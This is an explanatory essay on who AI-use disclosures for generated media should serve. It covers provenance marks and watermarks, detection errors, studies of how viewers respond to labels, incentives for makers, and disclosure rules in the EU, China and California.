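# Who AI-use disclosures should serve, and how the choice of audience affects honest reporting

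## What an AI-use disclosure says and who can read it

An AI-use disclosure is a statement that AI generated, altered or helped to make a piece of work, such as a news article, song, advertisement or school essay. A person can make the statement, for example by writing "made with AI" under a picture, or software can attach it to a file automatically. Disclosure became a policy question when consumer AI tools let anyone produce convincing text and images in seconds. Some platforms and academic publishers now ask for it. In the European Union, it has been a legal duty for certain content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

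These rules call for different statements from different people, as an example from advertising illustrates. A travel agency wants to advertise a beach holiday but has no photographer on site, so an employee types a description into an image generator and gets back a photorealistic bay with white sand and palm trees. The agency posts the picture on a social media platform with a price and a booking link, and somebody scrolling past stops to look. The agency is the maker because it publishes the picture and knows where it came from. The platform is an intermediary between the maker and the public.

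### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose the employee used ChatGPT. OpenAI puts two signals into images from its tools, so the file carries a disclosure before the agency has decided anything. One signal is a Content Credential, a signed record in the file's metadata (the descriptive data that travels with a file). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, develops the standard for these credentials. Provenance is the record of where content came from and how it has changed.

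The image tool records facts about the file, such as when it was made and with what software. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the image. Then it signs the record with a private key. A program with the matching public key can later confirm who signed the record and that neither the record nor the image has changed since.

The other signal is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is embedded in the image's pixels. It carries much less information than the signed record, but it is more likely to survive changes to the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that taking a screenshot, resizing an image or changing its file format can destroy metadata, while a watermark has a better chance of remaining. Both signals are machine-readable marks, which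 software can detect but people looking at the beach picture won't notice.

The agency can then write "AI-generated image" in the caption, put an icon on the picture, tick a box in the platform's upload form, or do nothing. A visible label takes almost no effort. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, the employee could have had one drawn into the picture by asking for it in the prompt.

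The platform may then add its own tag, based on the marks in the file or the agency's answer in the upload form, but many platforms use neither. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) searched the public pages of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 18 asked users to disclose AI-generated content or labelled it automatically, and 13 had no explicit rules on it.

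The viewer at the end of the chain sees whatever the others have chosen to show. The viewer could save the picture and upload it to OpenAI's public checking tool, but hardly anyone will do that for a holiday advertisement.

### Four questions about one picture

By now there may be four separate statements about the same beach.

| Statement | Who makes it | What it claims | Form | Who receives it |
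|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record in the file | The company behind the image generator | Its tool generated this picture | Machine-readable mark | Anyone with suitable software |
| Caption under the post | The agency | The picture is AI-generated | Visible label | Every viewer |
| Ticked box in the upload form | The agency | The post contains AI-made material | Private report | The platform |
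| Tag above the post | The platform | A mark or a declaration indicates AI use | Visible label | Viewers on that platform |

Who makes the statement matters because the parties know different things. The company behind the generator can confirm that its model produced the file, but it cannot know that the file was later used to sell a holiday. The platform knows only what it learns from the marks and the agency. The agency knows all of this, but it has the most reason to keep quiet because it could lose bookings if a label puts customers off.

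EU law distinguishes the provider, which supplies the AI system, from the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses it. The European Commission would not treat the travel agency as a deployer if the agency had merely commissioned an advertising firm and had no say over whether or how that firm used AI.

Most of the confusion about AI-use disclosures is over what they claim. Suppose an agency uses AI to remove a construction crane from a real photograph of a beach. The picture would count as AI-generated on TikTok, where the definition quoted by Gao and colleagues covers anything AI has "generated or modified". It would not count on Pixiv, an art-sharing platform, because its definition requires AI to have carried out all or most of the production. Only nine of the 40 platforms defined the term or a related one.

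Other vocabularies make finer distinctions. The IPTC, the press industry's metadata standards body, publishes a list of "digital source types" that software can write into a file. It has separate values for a picture made entirely by a generative model, a camera original, and art that a person drew with digital tools. The photograph with its crane removed would fit another value, which IPTC's *NewsCodes Concept* (2023) defines as a composite of AI output with other media.

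PayTechLaw's *AI Act* describes three versions of the EU's optional icons. The basic icon covers any AI involvement in content that the law requires deployers to label. The second is for content that AI generated entirely, apart from the prompting. The third is for human-made content that someone has partly changed with AI, such as genuine photographs of an empty apartment that AI has altered. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* reports that the drafters removed an earlier taxonomy separating AI-generated from AI-assisted content.

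AI assistance is the hardest case to put into a short label. If a chatbot wrote the caption under an untouched photograph, "made with AI" is accurate but will probably mislead, since most people will think it refers to the photograph. *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) makes this point with a supermarket commercial. A viewer needs to know whether AI made the jingle or the people on screen, and a label that covers the whole advertisement leaves that unclear. A label that names the task, such as "AI removed a crane from this photograph," is longer but more honest.

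A disclosure can be a visible label, a machine-readable mark, or a report that goes only to an intermediary or regulator. Small design choices matter in each form. The European Commission tested its icons on users, and CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people recognised the basic icon better with a word such as "modified" beside it.

The form of a disclosure only partly determines who receives it. A mark in the file is in principle open to everybody, but in practice it reaches only people who have the software and think to use it, and Villegas Bravo doubts that the average person will ever check an image's metadata. The European Commission therefore does not let deployers who must label a deepfake rely on the provider's hidden mark. Viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without any tool.

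### Disclosure, detection and truth

If the agency discloses nothing, the platform might still discover how the picture was made. Finding AI use without the maker's statement is called detection. The platform can either look for a mark that the generator left or run a classifier, a program that estimates from the content itself whether a machine produced it.

A search for metadata or a watermark can miss real AI use. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, lists several reasons. Somebody may have stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark, or the picture may come from an older model or from another company's, which the tool does not cover. OpenAI therefore tells developers that "not detected" does not prove human origin. The gap is wide because the makers of many image tools have little incentive to adopt marks at all, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts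 C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out. An agency that wants to avoid a mark can use one of those tools.

Detection can also make the opposite error and flag human work as AI-made. Text is especially prone to this error because copying and pasting removes metadata, so the checker has to guess from word choice. Villegas Bravo warns that students may be accused of cheating on this basis, and *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) cites evidence that text detectors are consistently biased against people writing in English as a second language.

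A small error rate can still produce many false flags. Suppose AI made 1,000 of 10,000 holiday pictures, and a classifier catches 80 per cent of the AI pictures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 800 AI pictures and 180 genuine photographs, so nearly one in five flagged pictures would be genuine. A stricter setting would flag fewer genuine photographs but miss more AI pictures.

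Customers can't tell from an AI label whether an advertisement is accurate. A travel agency might prominently label a generated beach image that closely matches the resort, while a rival posts an unretouched photograph of a lovely beach forty kilometres from the hotel it is selling. Customers would get an accurate idea of their holiday from the generated image but be deceived by the photograph.

The European Commission's reading of the law distinguishes authenticity, which concerns whether content is what it purports to be in its source or creation, from truthfulness, which concerns whether what it represents is factually correct. C2PA says its standard can establish that a record is intact and who signed it, but cannot alone establish that a picture is accurate. The IPTC left the word "deepfake" out of its vocabulary because its terms describe how somebody made an item, not what they intended.

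### Why a maker might keep quiet

Whether the agency tells the truth depends a good deal on what it would lose by doing so. An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. It need not be good or fair.

Suppose Ana and Ben run small travel agencies that compete for the same 100 bookings a month, and both advertise with AI-generated pictures of beaches. If both label their pictures, or neither does, each gets 50 bookings. If only one does, that agency gets 30 and the other gets 70. These numbers are made up and assume that a label drives some customers away.

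If Ben stays silent, Ana gets 50 bookings by staying silent and 30 by labeling. If Ben labels, she gets 70 by staying silent and 50 by labeling. Either way, she gains 20 bookings by staying silent, and Ben's position is the same, so in equilibrium neither labels. They would also get 50 bookings each if both labeled, but each would then have a reason to drop the label.

Now the platform starts checking. It catches a silent agency half the time and imposes a sanction worth 60 bookings, so an agency that stays silent loses 30 bookings on average. If Ben labels, Ana gets 50 by labelling and 40 (70 minus 30) by concealing. If Ben stays silent, she gets 30 by labelling and 20 by concealing. Labelling is now better for her in both cases. Through incentives alone, the checks have produced a truthful equilibrium, in which no maker gains by concealing AI use, given how everyone else behaves.

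The same calculation shows why detection errors matter. If the platform caught only one silent agency in ten, the sanction would have to be worth more than 200 bookings to have the same effect. A third agent, who photographs real beaches and has nothing to disclose, would risk a penalty that large whenever the detector wrongly flagged their photos.

### Whose decision?

Rule-makers often leave open who a disclosure is for. For example, when the European Commission lists who benefits from machine-readable marks, it names everyone likely to come across the content, as well as authorities, researchers, civil society groups, the media, platforms, search engines, rightsholders and others. It is hard to design one statement for all of them.

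A more useful question about any given rule is whose decision the disclosure is meant to improve. Answering it requires identifying a particular person or body, the choice they face, and a reason to think the information would help them make it. Receiving a disclosure is not enough, since a viewer can read a label and be no better able to choose. For the beach picture, the decision might be the viewer's about whether to book, the platform's about whether to tag the post or take it down, or a consumer regulator's about whether to investigate the agency for misleading advertising.

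What an AI-use disclosure should say depends on whom it serves. If it is meant to help customers decide whether to book, the most helpful words are probably "this is not a photograph of the resort", and only the agency can write them. If it is meant to help a regulator investigate, a private report or a signed record in the file could be enough, without a label on the picture.

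## What end users, intermediaries and regulators each need from a disclosure

The case for serving each audience depends on whether a disclosure would improve one of its decisions without undue burden. End users often struggle to use disclosures well. Intermediaries can use them but may do so for their own ends, and regulators may not have the staff to use them.

### End users and deception

End users are the people who ultimately read, watch, hear or buy the work. They decide whether to believe, share, pay for or act on it.

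The usual argument for labelling starts from the premise that people cannot recognise AI-made content unaided, and the evidence supports this. In the experiment in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people correctly judged whether AI had written a news item only about 56 per cent of the time. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, showed 15 viewers AI-generated pictures. Fourteen recognised a picture with obvious flaws as AI-made, but only five recognised a satellite image. The argument then assumes that a label solves this problem, and that people who know how a picture was made will judge its claims better.

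The assumption about better judgement is the weak one because an AI image can be accurate and a photograph misleading, as with the two beach advertisements. Researchers therefore divide labels by purpose. A process-based label, such as "AI-generated", describes how somebody made the content. A harm-based label, such as "false" or "misleading", warns that the content may mislead. *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, an early paper on the subject, argues that anyone planning a labelling scheme should first decide its purpose.

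Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post, with one of several labels or none. The post contained an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. Every label lowered belief in the post's claim. In the first of two experiments, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The "AI-Generated" label made almost no difference to whether people said they would share or like the post.

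These results give only limited support for AI labels, because every image in the experiments was misleading, so a label that made people distrust everything would have scored just as well. To avoid this problem, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts each, mixing true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. People correctly rejected false claims 84.9 per cent of the time when an AI image had a label, and 82.1 per cent when it had none. But the labels also made them less willing to believe true claims that came with AI images. Overall, the people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

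Many viewers apparently take "AI-generated" to mean "probably false". In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan asked 877 German Instagram users whether the events in a series of pictures had really happened. The label "AI-generated" reduced belief by about as much as the label "Misleading", although the small print under both mentioned AI. People seem to understand what "AI-generated" means but still draw a conclusion about truth from it. MIT Sloan reports research in five countries in which people linked "AI generated" with how content was made, and "manipulated" with content that misleads.

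Villegas Bravo replies that a label puts the audience on notice so that they can check the claim, and that a fall in trust shows the label is working as intended. Yet she accepts that the average person scrolling through a feed will not investigate each item. A viewer who doesn't check is using the label as a rule of thumb, and its reliability depends on how often labelled content accompanies false claims. Distrusting every AI picture in a feed is sensible if nine in ten illustrate false claims, but if most are harmless illustrations, the same habit makes people reject true information.

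Text that argues for a position is a different case from text that reports facts. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that these messages moved opinion by almost ten percentage points, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the writer, and that most participants believed the label. This need not be a failure, since a good argument is no worse for coming from a machine. But a process label is unlikely to do much to protect voters from persuasion.

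### Label fatigue and the burden on the reader

Readers also have to notice a label, and they tend to stop noticing one that appears too often, which is called label fatigue. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, compares AI labels with cookie banners, which were supposed to offer a choice but trained many people to click "accept" without reading. On this view, labeling every retouched photograph makes people more likely to overlook the label on a fake video in an election week.

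The comparison is plausible, but direct evidence about AI labels is limited. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) told 40 people to read a disclosure before each news article, and six later said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. Some participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues also overlooked the label. Both results concern inattention over a short sitting. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that labels become less effective with repetition, but they showed each person only one post, so they could not test this.

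One response is to design better labels. Irfan proposes that regulators require tests of how many people can explain a label correctly and how many wrongly conclude that unlabelled content is genuine. Prajod and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that, compared with no notice, a one-line notice made them look longer and move their gaze around more, but a detailed notice did not. They suspect that a short notice leaves readers with an unanswered question. In interviews, readers liked the idea of opening the details only when they wanted them.

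Another option is to label fewer things, but the public may not accept that. In focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, most of the 18 participants ended up wanting a label on every AI-generated image because they could not agree on which ones were harmless enough to leave unlabeled.

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), in *In Transparency We Trust?*, also object that visible labels shift responsibility to people who already have too much information and too many choices. They prefer machine-readable marks and detection at the points where people create and distribute content. *Interrupting the Chain* offers some support for their worry. People spotted fake news 71.2 per cent of the time in their first ten judgements and 60.9 per cent in judgements 21 to 30. The analysis was exploratory and did not involve labels, but it suggests that checking gets harder with volume. For some harms,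 a label also comes too late, as when somebody circulates a fake sexual image of a real person.

This is a good objection to relying on labels alone, but a weaker one to having them at all, since a label that some readers ignore is still there for others to consult. In LeeYouk's study, 14 of 15 viewers said that detailed information about how AI was used helped them decide how much to trust an image. Often they decided to trust it less. Many were comfortable with the disclosure but still doubted the picture, which is reasonable after learning that a war photograph is synthetic.

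### The right to know

Some people want to know how a work was made even when the answer has no bearing on its accuracy. A label that describes the process is the right kind for them, so the objection that it doesn't settle what is true doesn't apply. This argument assumes only that it is legitimate to care whether a human made a work, and that makers owe an answer to people who do.

Disclosure can matter to listeners even if an AI song sounds just as good as a human one, because people choose with more than quality in mind. Somebody may buy a handmade bowl because they want their money to go to a potter, and a factory copy would defeat the purpose even if nobody could tell the two apart. Participants in the focus groups made the same point about supporting human artists, and one wanted labels to distinguish their "genuine work" from AI images.

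The claim that makers owe an answer is harder to defend. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, cite a survey of over 6,000 people in which 93.8 per cent of news readers wanted journalists to disclose AI use. They also cite an advertising survey in which 60 per cent thought disclosure necessary when AI writes the product descriptions and taglines. These figures show that people want disclosure, but wanting it does not give them a right to it. Makers also have interests to protect, and seven of the 15 creators in LeeYouk's study worried that others would reuse their prompts if they published them.

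The maker's duty to disclose AI use seems strongest where the audience reasonably assumes that a person made the work and is paying partly for that. It is weak where nobody cares or assumes anything about who made it, as with the wording of a parking notice. Even where the duty is strong, one sentence is normally enough, and the maker can keep the prompts private.

### Where readers and writers disagree

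Fang and colleagues then asked when people consider disclosure necessary. In August 2025, they gave 727 adults in the United States one vignette each, a description of an invented situation, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. Some participants imagined reading a text and others imagined writing it. The text could be a personal statement for a school, a cover letter, a software tutorial, a history article, a science fiction story or a travel blog.

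The vignettes also varied four facts about the use of AI:

- whether the writer could have produced similar work without it
- how much effort the writer put in
- whether the writer steered the AI towards a clear plan or let it take the lead
- whether the writer copied the AI's text or used it only for reference

Readers were more likely than writers to call disclosure necessary. Writers' odds of saying yes were 79.7 per cent lower, where odds are the number of yes answers for each no. If 50 of 100 readers said yes, about 17 of 100 writers would.

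That figure is for the statistical model's baseline case, in which the AI took the lead. The coefficient for writers relative to readers is −1.593 in log-odds, but 1.547 is added back when the writer had steered the AI towards a plan, which almost closes the gap. Readers cared a great deal about whether the AI had led the writing. Writers were no more willing to disclose when it had, and if anything were less willing.

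Fang and colleagues found that copying the AI's text nearly verbatim multiplied the odds that respondents would call disclosure necessary by about two and a half. The writer's effort and the purpose of the text made no detectable difference. They also report that disclosure seemed more necessary when the writer could not have managed without AI than when the writer could have. But their appendix swaps the wording of these two conditions, so the direction of that result is uncertain.

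The participants were imagining a situation and had nothing at stake. Fang and colleagues think the true gap may be larger, because people imagining themselves as writers may have wanted to appear honest. If the pattern holds outside the survey, a rule that lets makers decide what is worth disclosing will fail in the cases readers care about most, where the AI led. A yes-or-no label would also leave out how the writer had used AI, which is what readers were responding to.

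### Intermediaries

Intermediaries decide what reaches the public and who gets paid for it. A platform ranks posts, a journal accepts or rejects papers, and a music service divides royalties. Knowing about AI use can improve these decisions. An editor who learns that a chatbot drafted an article can check it for invented sources. A publisher buying an illustration may need to know how much of it a person made, because the copyright may depend on that. Intermediaries therefore need more detail than a label can hold, including which tool the maker used, on which parts, with what source material, and who checked the result.

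The main argument for informing intermediaries is scale, because one decision by a platform can spare millions of readers from making their own. In the EU, platforms that restrict content file a statement of reasons in a public database. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, found about 153 million statements in the category "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million reported removals, 19 million reported demotions, which make a post less visible, and only 1.4 million reported labels. The category describes the type of content, so platforms may have acted on these posts for reasons other than their being synthetic. Platforms may also apply labels that they don't report in the database. Still, the figures show that platforms routinely use much stronger tools than labels.

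This argument depends on the maker's report being accurate, and honest makers can get it wrong. LeeYouk asked 15 creators to describe how AI had contributed to the same three images. For one that was entirely AI-generated, nine chose "scene simulation", others chose "visual enhancement" or "scene extension", and one chose "audio cleanup", which can't apply to a still image. Clear definitions with examples would remove some of this confusion. An intermediary can also compare the report with any marks in the file.

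A more serious objection is that an intermediary's commercial interests may differ from the public's. AI content is cheap to supply, and a platform that earns money from attention has little reason to make a label prominent if it discourages viewing. Irfan points out that YouTube often places its disclosure in the expanded description, which many viewers never open. Half of the focus-group participants worried about the power a platform or an authority would gain by running a labelling system.

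The interests of intermediaries and the public sometimes coincide. A journal that prints invented citations damages its own reputation, and a marketplace full of misdescribed goods will lose customers. Where their interests differ, the public needs an outside check on what intermediaries do with the information, such as audits by researchers.

Makers also need protection, because an intermediary's mistakes can harm them. Sekwenz cites an analysis of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok in which 37.3 per cent of the videos examined had a warning despite containing benign information. If an intermediary made a similar mistake about AI use and demoted a photographer's work, the photographer could lose most of their audience without knowing why. Intermediaries that act on disclosures should therefore explain their decisions and let makers appeal.

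### Regulators

Regulators and courts act when readers and intermediaries cannot or do not want to stop a harm. They decide whether to investigate, whom to punish, and whether a rule needs changing.

Authorities need disclosures that can serve as evidence. Someone whose voice appears in a fraudulent advertisement usually cannot find out who made it, so an authority has to. Villegas Bravo treats enforcement as a separate purpose of disclosure, alongside the viewer's freedom to judge. A record of origin can help a copyright holder trace a copy to its source, or help a defamed person show a judge that a video is synthetic. The record has to identify the tool, the time and, ideally, the maker, and it has to survive long enough to reach a court.

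A duty to disclose helps regulators even though fraudsters won't comply, because it makes failing to disclose an offence in itself. The regulator can then act without first proving that the content was false or that its maker intended to deceive. Regulators may also catch careless fraudsters through marks that the generator adds automatically.

Capacity is a harder problem. The EU database received an average of about 160,000 synthetic-media statements a day, more than any agency could read. An enforcement agency can instead work from complaints and use the records when a case arises.

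Regulators could also use disclosures to produce statistics, such as how much political advertising uses AI, but more reports would not necessarily make those statistics better. Sekwenz warns that the EU database cannot measure how common synthetic media are, because it counts platforms' statements rather than individual items and reflects how each platform chooses to report. An agency would get a better estimate by sampling a few thousand posts at random and checking them against one definition.

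Privacy is the most serious objection, because it gets stronger as the evidence gets better. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh warn that software which records every step of an edit can become surveillance of designers and artists, and can expose people who make political material in secret for their own safety. A satirist's lawful video would be as traceable as a fraudster's fake. One compromise is for the file to record that AI was used and with which tool, while the tool's company keeps the user's identity and releases it only on a court order. That would protect people where the courts are independent but do little for dissidents elsewhere. Experts disagree about the balance, as they did at the meeting described in Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy*.

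### Four hard cases

A week before an election, a video shows a candidate insulting veterans, which she never did. The deception argument is strongest here, but "AI-generated" is too weak a label because campaigns also use AI for harmless animations. Viewers need to know that she did not say it. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, a useful but modest effect.

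EU law requires deployers to disclose that a video of an election candidate is a deepfake, but someone who made it to damage her will not comply. The platform can label the video or stop its spread within hours, if it is willing to lose the traffic. A regulator will probably act too late to affect the election, though its investigation may deter the next forger.

A candidate caught on a genuine recording may dismiss it as AI-generated, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. In that case, a provenance record made by the camera would help viewers and journalists more than any AI label.

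A student writes her own personal statement for a school application and has AI correct the grammar. The end user is the admissions officer, who wants to judge her ability. One participant in the vignette study thought officers have a right to know whether the writer "knows grammar, spelling, and how to structure a sentence". That is a fair point if the school is assessing grammar. If it is assessing ideas, the label "AI-assisted" will mislead the officer, because it would also apply to a student who had a chatbot write everything.

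The school can solve most of the problem by publishing a rule that everyone may use grammar tools, or by testing writing under supervision. Regulators have no decision to make, and Sekwenz notes that minor edits may fall outside the EU's duties. Makers who want to disclose anyway can follow the example of Fang and colleagues, who state in their paper that they used Grammarly to check grammar and ChatGPT to improve some sentences, then edited extensively themselves.

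Patients given an AI-drafted medical leaflet that a doctor has checked must decide whether to follow its advice, so the useful facts for them are who vouches for it and when that person last reviewed it. A label saying that AI wrote the first draft could do harm if patients react as the survey participants did to labelled images and doubt correct advice. The EU requires labels on AI text about matters of public interest, but it exempts text that has had human review and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility, so the leaflet would probably be exempt.

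The exception is justified only if the review is careful, and a doctor who approves fifty leaflets in an hour has checked very little. The hospital needs to know that AI wrote the draft so that it can allow enough time for checking. It should also keep a record of the review in case the advice injures someone. A note on the back of the leaflet could state the origin for patients who care about it for its own sake.

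An AI-composed song usually makes no factual claim, so the case for disclosure rests mostly on the right to know rather than on preventing deception. A listener who wants to support human musicians needs to know whether a person wrote and performed it. The music service needs to know which parts AI made, since a person may have written the words while AI produced the tune, and this affects royalties and copyright. A regulator has little to do unless the voice imitates a real singer or somebody sells the song under a false name. Disclosure is technically easier for songs than for text. According to Villegas Bravo, people tend to reshare the original audio file to preserve its quality, so the metadata stays with it.

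### Why one label is not enough

The four cases call for different information.

| Case | End user | Intermediary | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate video | That she never said it, while they are watching | Within hours, whether it is fake and where the copies are | Who made it and with which tool |
| Corrected essay | How much of the thinking and wording is the applicant's | Nothing | Nothing |
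| Medical leaflet | Who checked the advice, and when | That AI wrote the draft | A record of the review, if the advice causes injury |
| Song | Whether a person wrote and performed it | Who created which part | Whose voice it is, if a singer complains |

Who should write the disclosure also depends on the case. The student can describe her own essay accurately, but the person who faked the candidate's video will never write the disclosure its viewers need, so the platform, a fact-checker or the candidate has to provide it.

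A single label would not work even for the song, where one honest musician could supply all the information. Listeners want a few words on the screen, such as "AI-generated music, lyrics by a person". The music service wants an account of each part, which might include prompts that the musician regards as trade secrets. A regulator looking into a cloned voice wants the musician's identity and the history of the file. Most listeners would skip a label containing all of this, and the musician would have to publish details that only the service or a court could use. If the label held only the few words for listeners, the service could not work out the royalties and the regulator would not know whom to question.

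## Which audiences current rules choose, and how platforms handle the marks

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the limits of a single label by requiring several disclosures from different parties. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark their tools' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers must disclose AI use to people, but only for certain kinds of content. Much of this content reaches the public through platforms, which Article 50 does not require to pass on either the mark or the disclosure.

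### Marks for software, labels for people

The provider must mark the output and offer a way to detect the mark. In its July 2026 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission says that doing only one of these is not enough. The marks are meant for everyone on the Commission's long list of beneficiaries, but they serve some better than others.

Article 50 requires the information to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. For the hidden marks, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when somebody opens the detection tool to verify a particular item. The provider has therefore complied even if nobody who sees the beach picture ever checks it.

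The marks also give little information to the people who do check them. Providers don't have to record a file's history, and the Commission says they should not process information about the content's creator for marking purposes. This addresses much of the worry about surveillance of artists and dissidents, but it makes enforcement harder for regulators. The mark on a fake video of a candidate may lead them to the tool that made it but won't identify the forger.

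Small corrections need no mark. The Commission's examples include fixing grammar, removing red-eye and adjusting colours. Summarising a text needs a mark, as does removing an object from a photograph if the removal changes what the picture means. Erasing a construction crane beside a beach hotel probably needs one, since a customer would learn something about the holiday from seeing the crane.

The organisation using the tool has a narrower duty, but its disclosures are meant for the public. It must visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes, which in EU law include far more than swapped faces. A deepfake resembles a person, object, place, entity or event that exists or plausibly could, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", whatever its maker intended. A generated sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake. Neither is a real car in front of a generated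 landscape, as long as the advertisement does not mislead people about the car. The travel agency's case is different because the agency is selling the landscape, and customers would probably mistake a generated bay for the real one.

When deciding whether something is a deepfake, the organisation must consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the content, including children and older people who may be easier to mislead. The image generator's hidden mark doesn't count as a label, and neither does a notice buried in the terms of use or under several layers of menus. The rule is lighter for films, satire and other evidently creative works, where the disclosure must not spoil the work.

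A similar duty covers AI text on matters of public interest, though the editorial exception would probably exempt the medical leaflet. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. The rule does not cover novels or ordinary product descriptions.

The biggest gap for viewers is the exemption for personal use. People who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity have no duty to label anything, and the Commission says this covers people who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from doing so counts as a professional, so a paid influencer has to label. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) point out that the exemption could apply to a large share of social media users. Exempt users' deepfakes still carry the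 provider's hidden mark if the tool added one and nobody removed it, but viewers will learn of it only if the platform reads the mark and shows them a label.

### Platforms have encouragement, not orders

Under the AI Act, a platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer. The European Commission "strongly" encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but the Act does not make them liable if they don't.

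A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, public security and fundamental rights. The law lists prominent labels on realistic fakes, whether or not they were made with AI, as one possible measure, but Rijsbosch and colleagues note that a platform may choose others. The Commission's 2024 guidance on elections goes further and recommends that platforms label deepfakes and keep the labels when users reshare the content. Neither text specifies what a label should look like or how a platform should detect what needs one.

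The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives the details on marking. Signing is voluntary. The law firm Paul Weiss advises that signing is the simplest way to show compliance, since companies that don't sign must justify their own methods and can expect closer scrutiny. On 18 November 2026, the Commission counted 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers.

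Providers that sign the code must normally use two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither meets all the legal requirements alone. The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the content. Naming the tool and the company is only recommended, although an editor or a court would often want to know both. According to IPTC (2026), C2PA's standard is the only existing technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata.

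Signatories must also keep the marks they find in files that users put into their tools, and their terms must forbid users from deliberately removing marks. But when a signatory runs a social media platform, the code only encourages it to preserve metadata there. Meta and Google, which own Instagram and YouTube, have signed the providers' part. TikTok and X are not on the November list.

The code is more specific about who can read the marks. Detection must be free, except that small providers may charge for very heavy use. Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access. Everyone else should have a usable tool if the content may reach the general public.

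Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is the only layer of marking, and the code exempts very short texts. Paul Weiss puts the limit at 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 150 words. Because watermarks in text are less reliable, the provider may restrict the detector to verified experts for now. The restriction is sensible, because an uncertain result could easily lead to an accusation against a student. But ordinary readers may then have no way to check an article for the mark, and have to rely on what the publisher chooses to say.

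Deployers that sign the code accept rules about how to design and place labels. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes labels or icons that people notice immediately and that sit inside the content where possible. Unlike a caption, a label inside a picture stays when somebody copies the picture to another platform.

The duties to label deepfakes and public-interest text, and to mark output from newly launched generators, took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach. Deepfakes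 made before 2 August need no label, so unlabelled ones will circulate lawfully for years.

Until providers' watermark detectors work together, anyone checking a suspicious picture, such as a platform or fact-checker, has to try each company's tool in turn. IPTC gives 2 February 2027 as the code's deadline for fixing this, either by routing queries to the right detector or by putting a readable signpost to it in the content.

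### China, California and an academic conference

China and California also require disclosure by law, and both assign more of the work to platforms than the EU does. China's Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect in September 2025. They require AI services to put a hidden label in a file's metadata, and a visible one when the content could confuse or mislead the public. People who upload AI content must declare it.

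Chinese platforms then have to look for the hidden label and tell viewers how certain they are that a post is AI-generated. If the metadata confirms AI use, the platform labels the post as AI-generated. If only the uploader has declared it, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform has found traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI generation. A service may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. Authorities can check that record if the user doesn't label the copy.

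California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose image, video and audio generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The act does not require people who post the content to label it. An amendment passed in 2025 requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect marks that follow an established standard, show users the information in them, and refrain from knowingly removing them. If that works, Californian viewers will get a disclosure without having to trust whoever posted the content.

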